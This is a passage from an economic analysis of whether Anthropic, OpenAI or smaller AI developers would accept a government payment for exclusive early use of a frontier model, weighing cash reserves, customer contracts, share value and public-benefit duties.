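Anthropic would probably refuse to withhold a whole model for $2.55 billion. It already had about $147 billion to draw on, and its operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026. The payment would equal about 13 days of revenue in the example.

The company also needs customers more than it needs a single payment. It has promised to spend so much on computing that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", as it warns in its prospectus. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering businesses discounts for signing multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Those businesses would have less reason to sign if a government could buy the next model first. Shareholders might object too. At Sacra's valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 1 per cent fall in the share price would cost them $15 billion, almost six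 times the payment.

Anthropic's directors may consider more than money. Because the company is a public benefit corporation, they must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of other people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They might accept a low price to keep a dangerous model away from attackers while a government repaired its systems. But they could hardly use the same argument for a model valued mainly for doing office work better.

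OpenAI seems a more likely seller, because its 2025 costs were more than twice its revenue. But it raised $122 billion in March 2026, so it was not short of money either. Like Anthropic, it would risk losing customers who use both companies' models and move work between them after each release.

A small developer has much less to lose. If its revenue is $20 million a month and it loses all the affected work for three months, the formula gives a payment of only $34 million. A new laboratory with no customers would lose no current sales and might welcome the money for its next training run. The government's difficulty is that such a laboratory is unlikely to have the best model. An exception would be a small company with an unusually good specialised model, such as one that finds flaws in the software that runs power stations.

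A large developer might also accept if it was already holding a model back. While Anthropic's pause on general release lasts, it has no public sales of new frontier models to lose. A government could then pay the company to keep a new model from other trusted partners, and the price would depend on what those partners would have paid. Once its safeguards were ready for a public launch, each further month of exclusive use would cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars.
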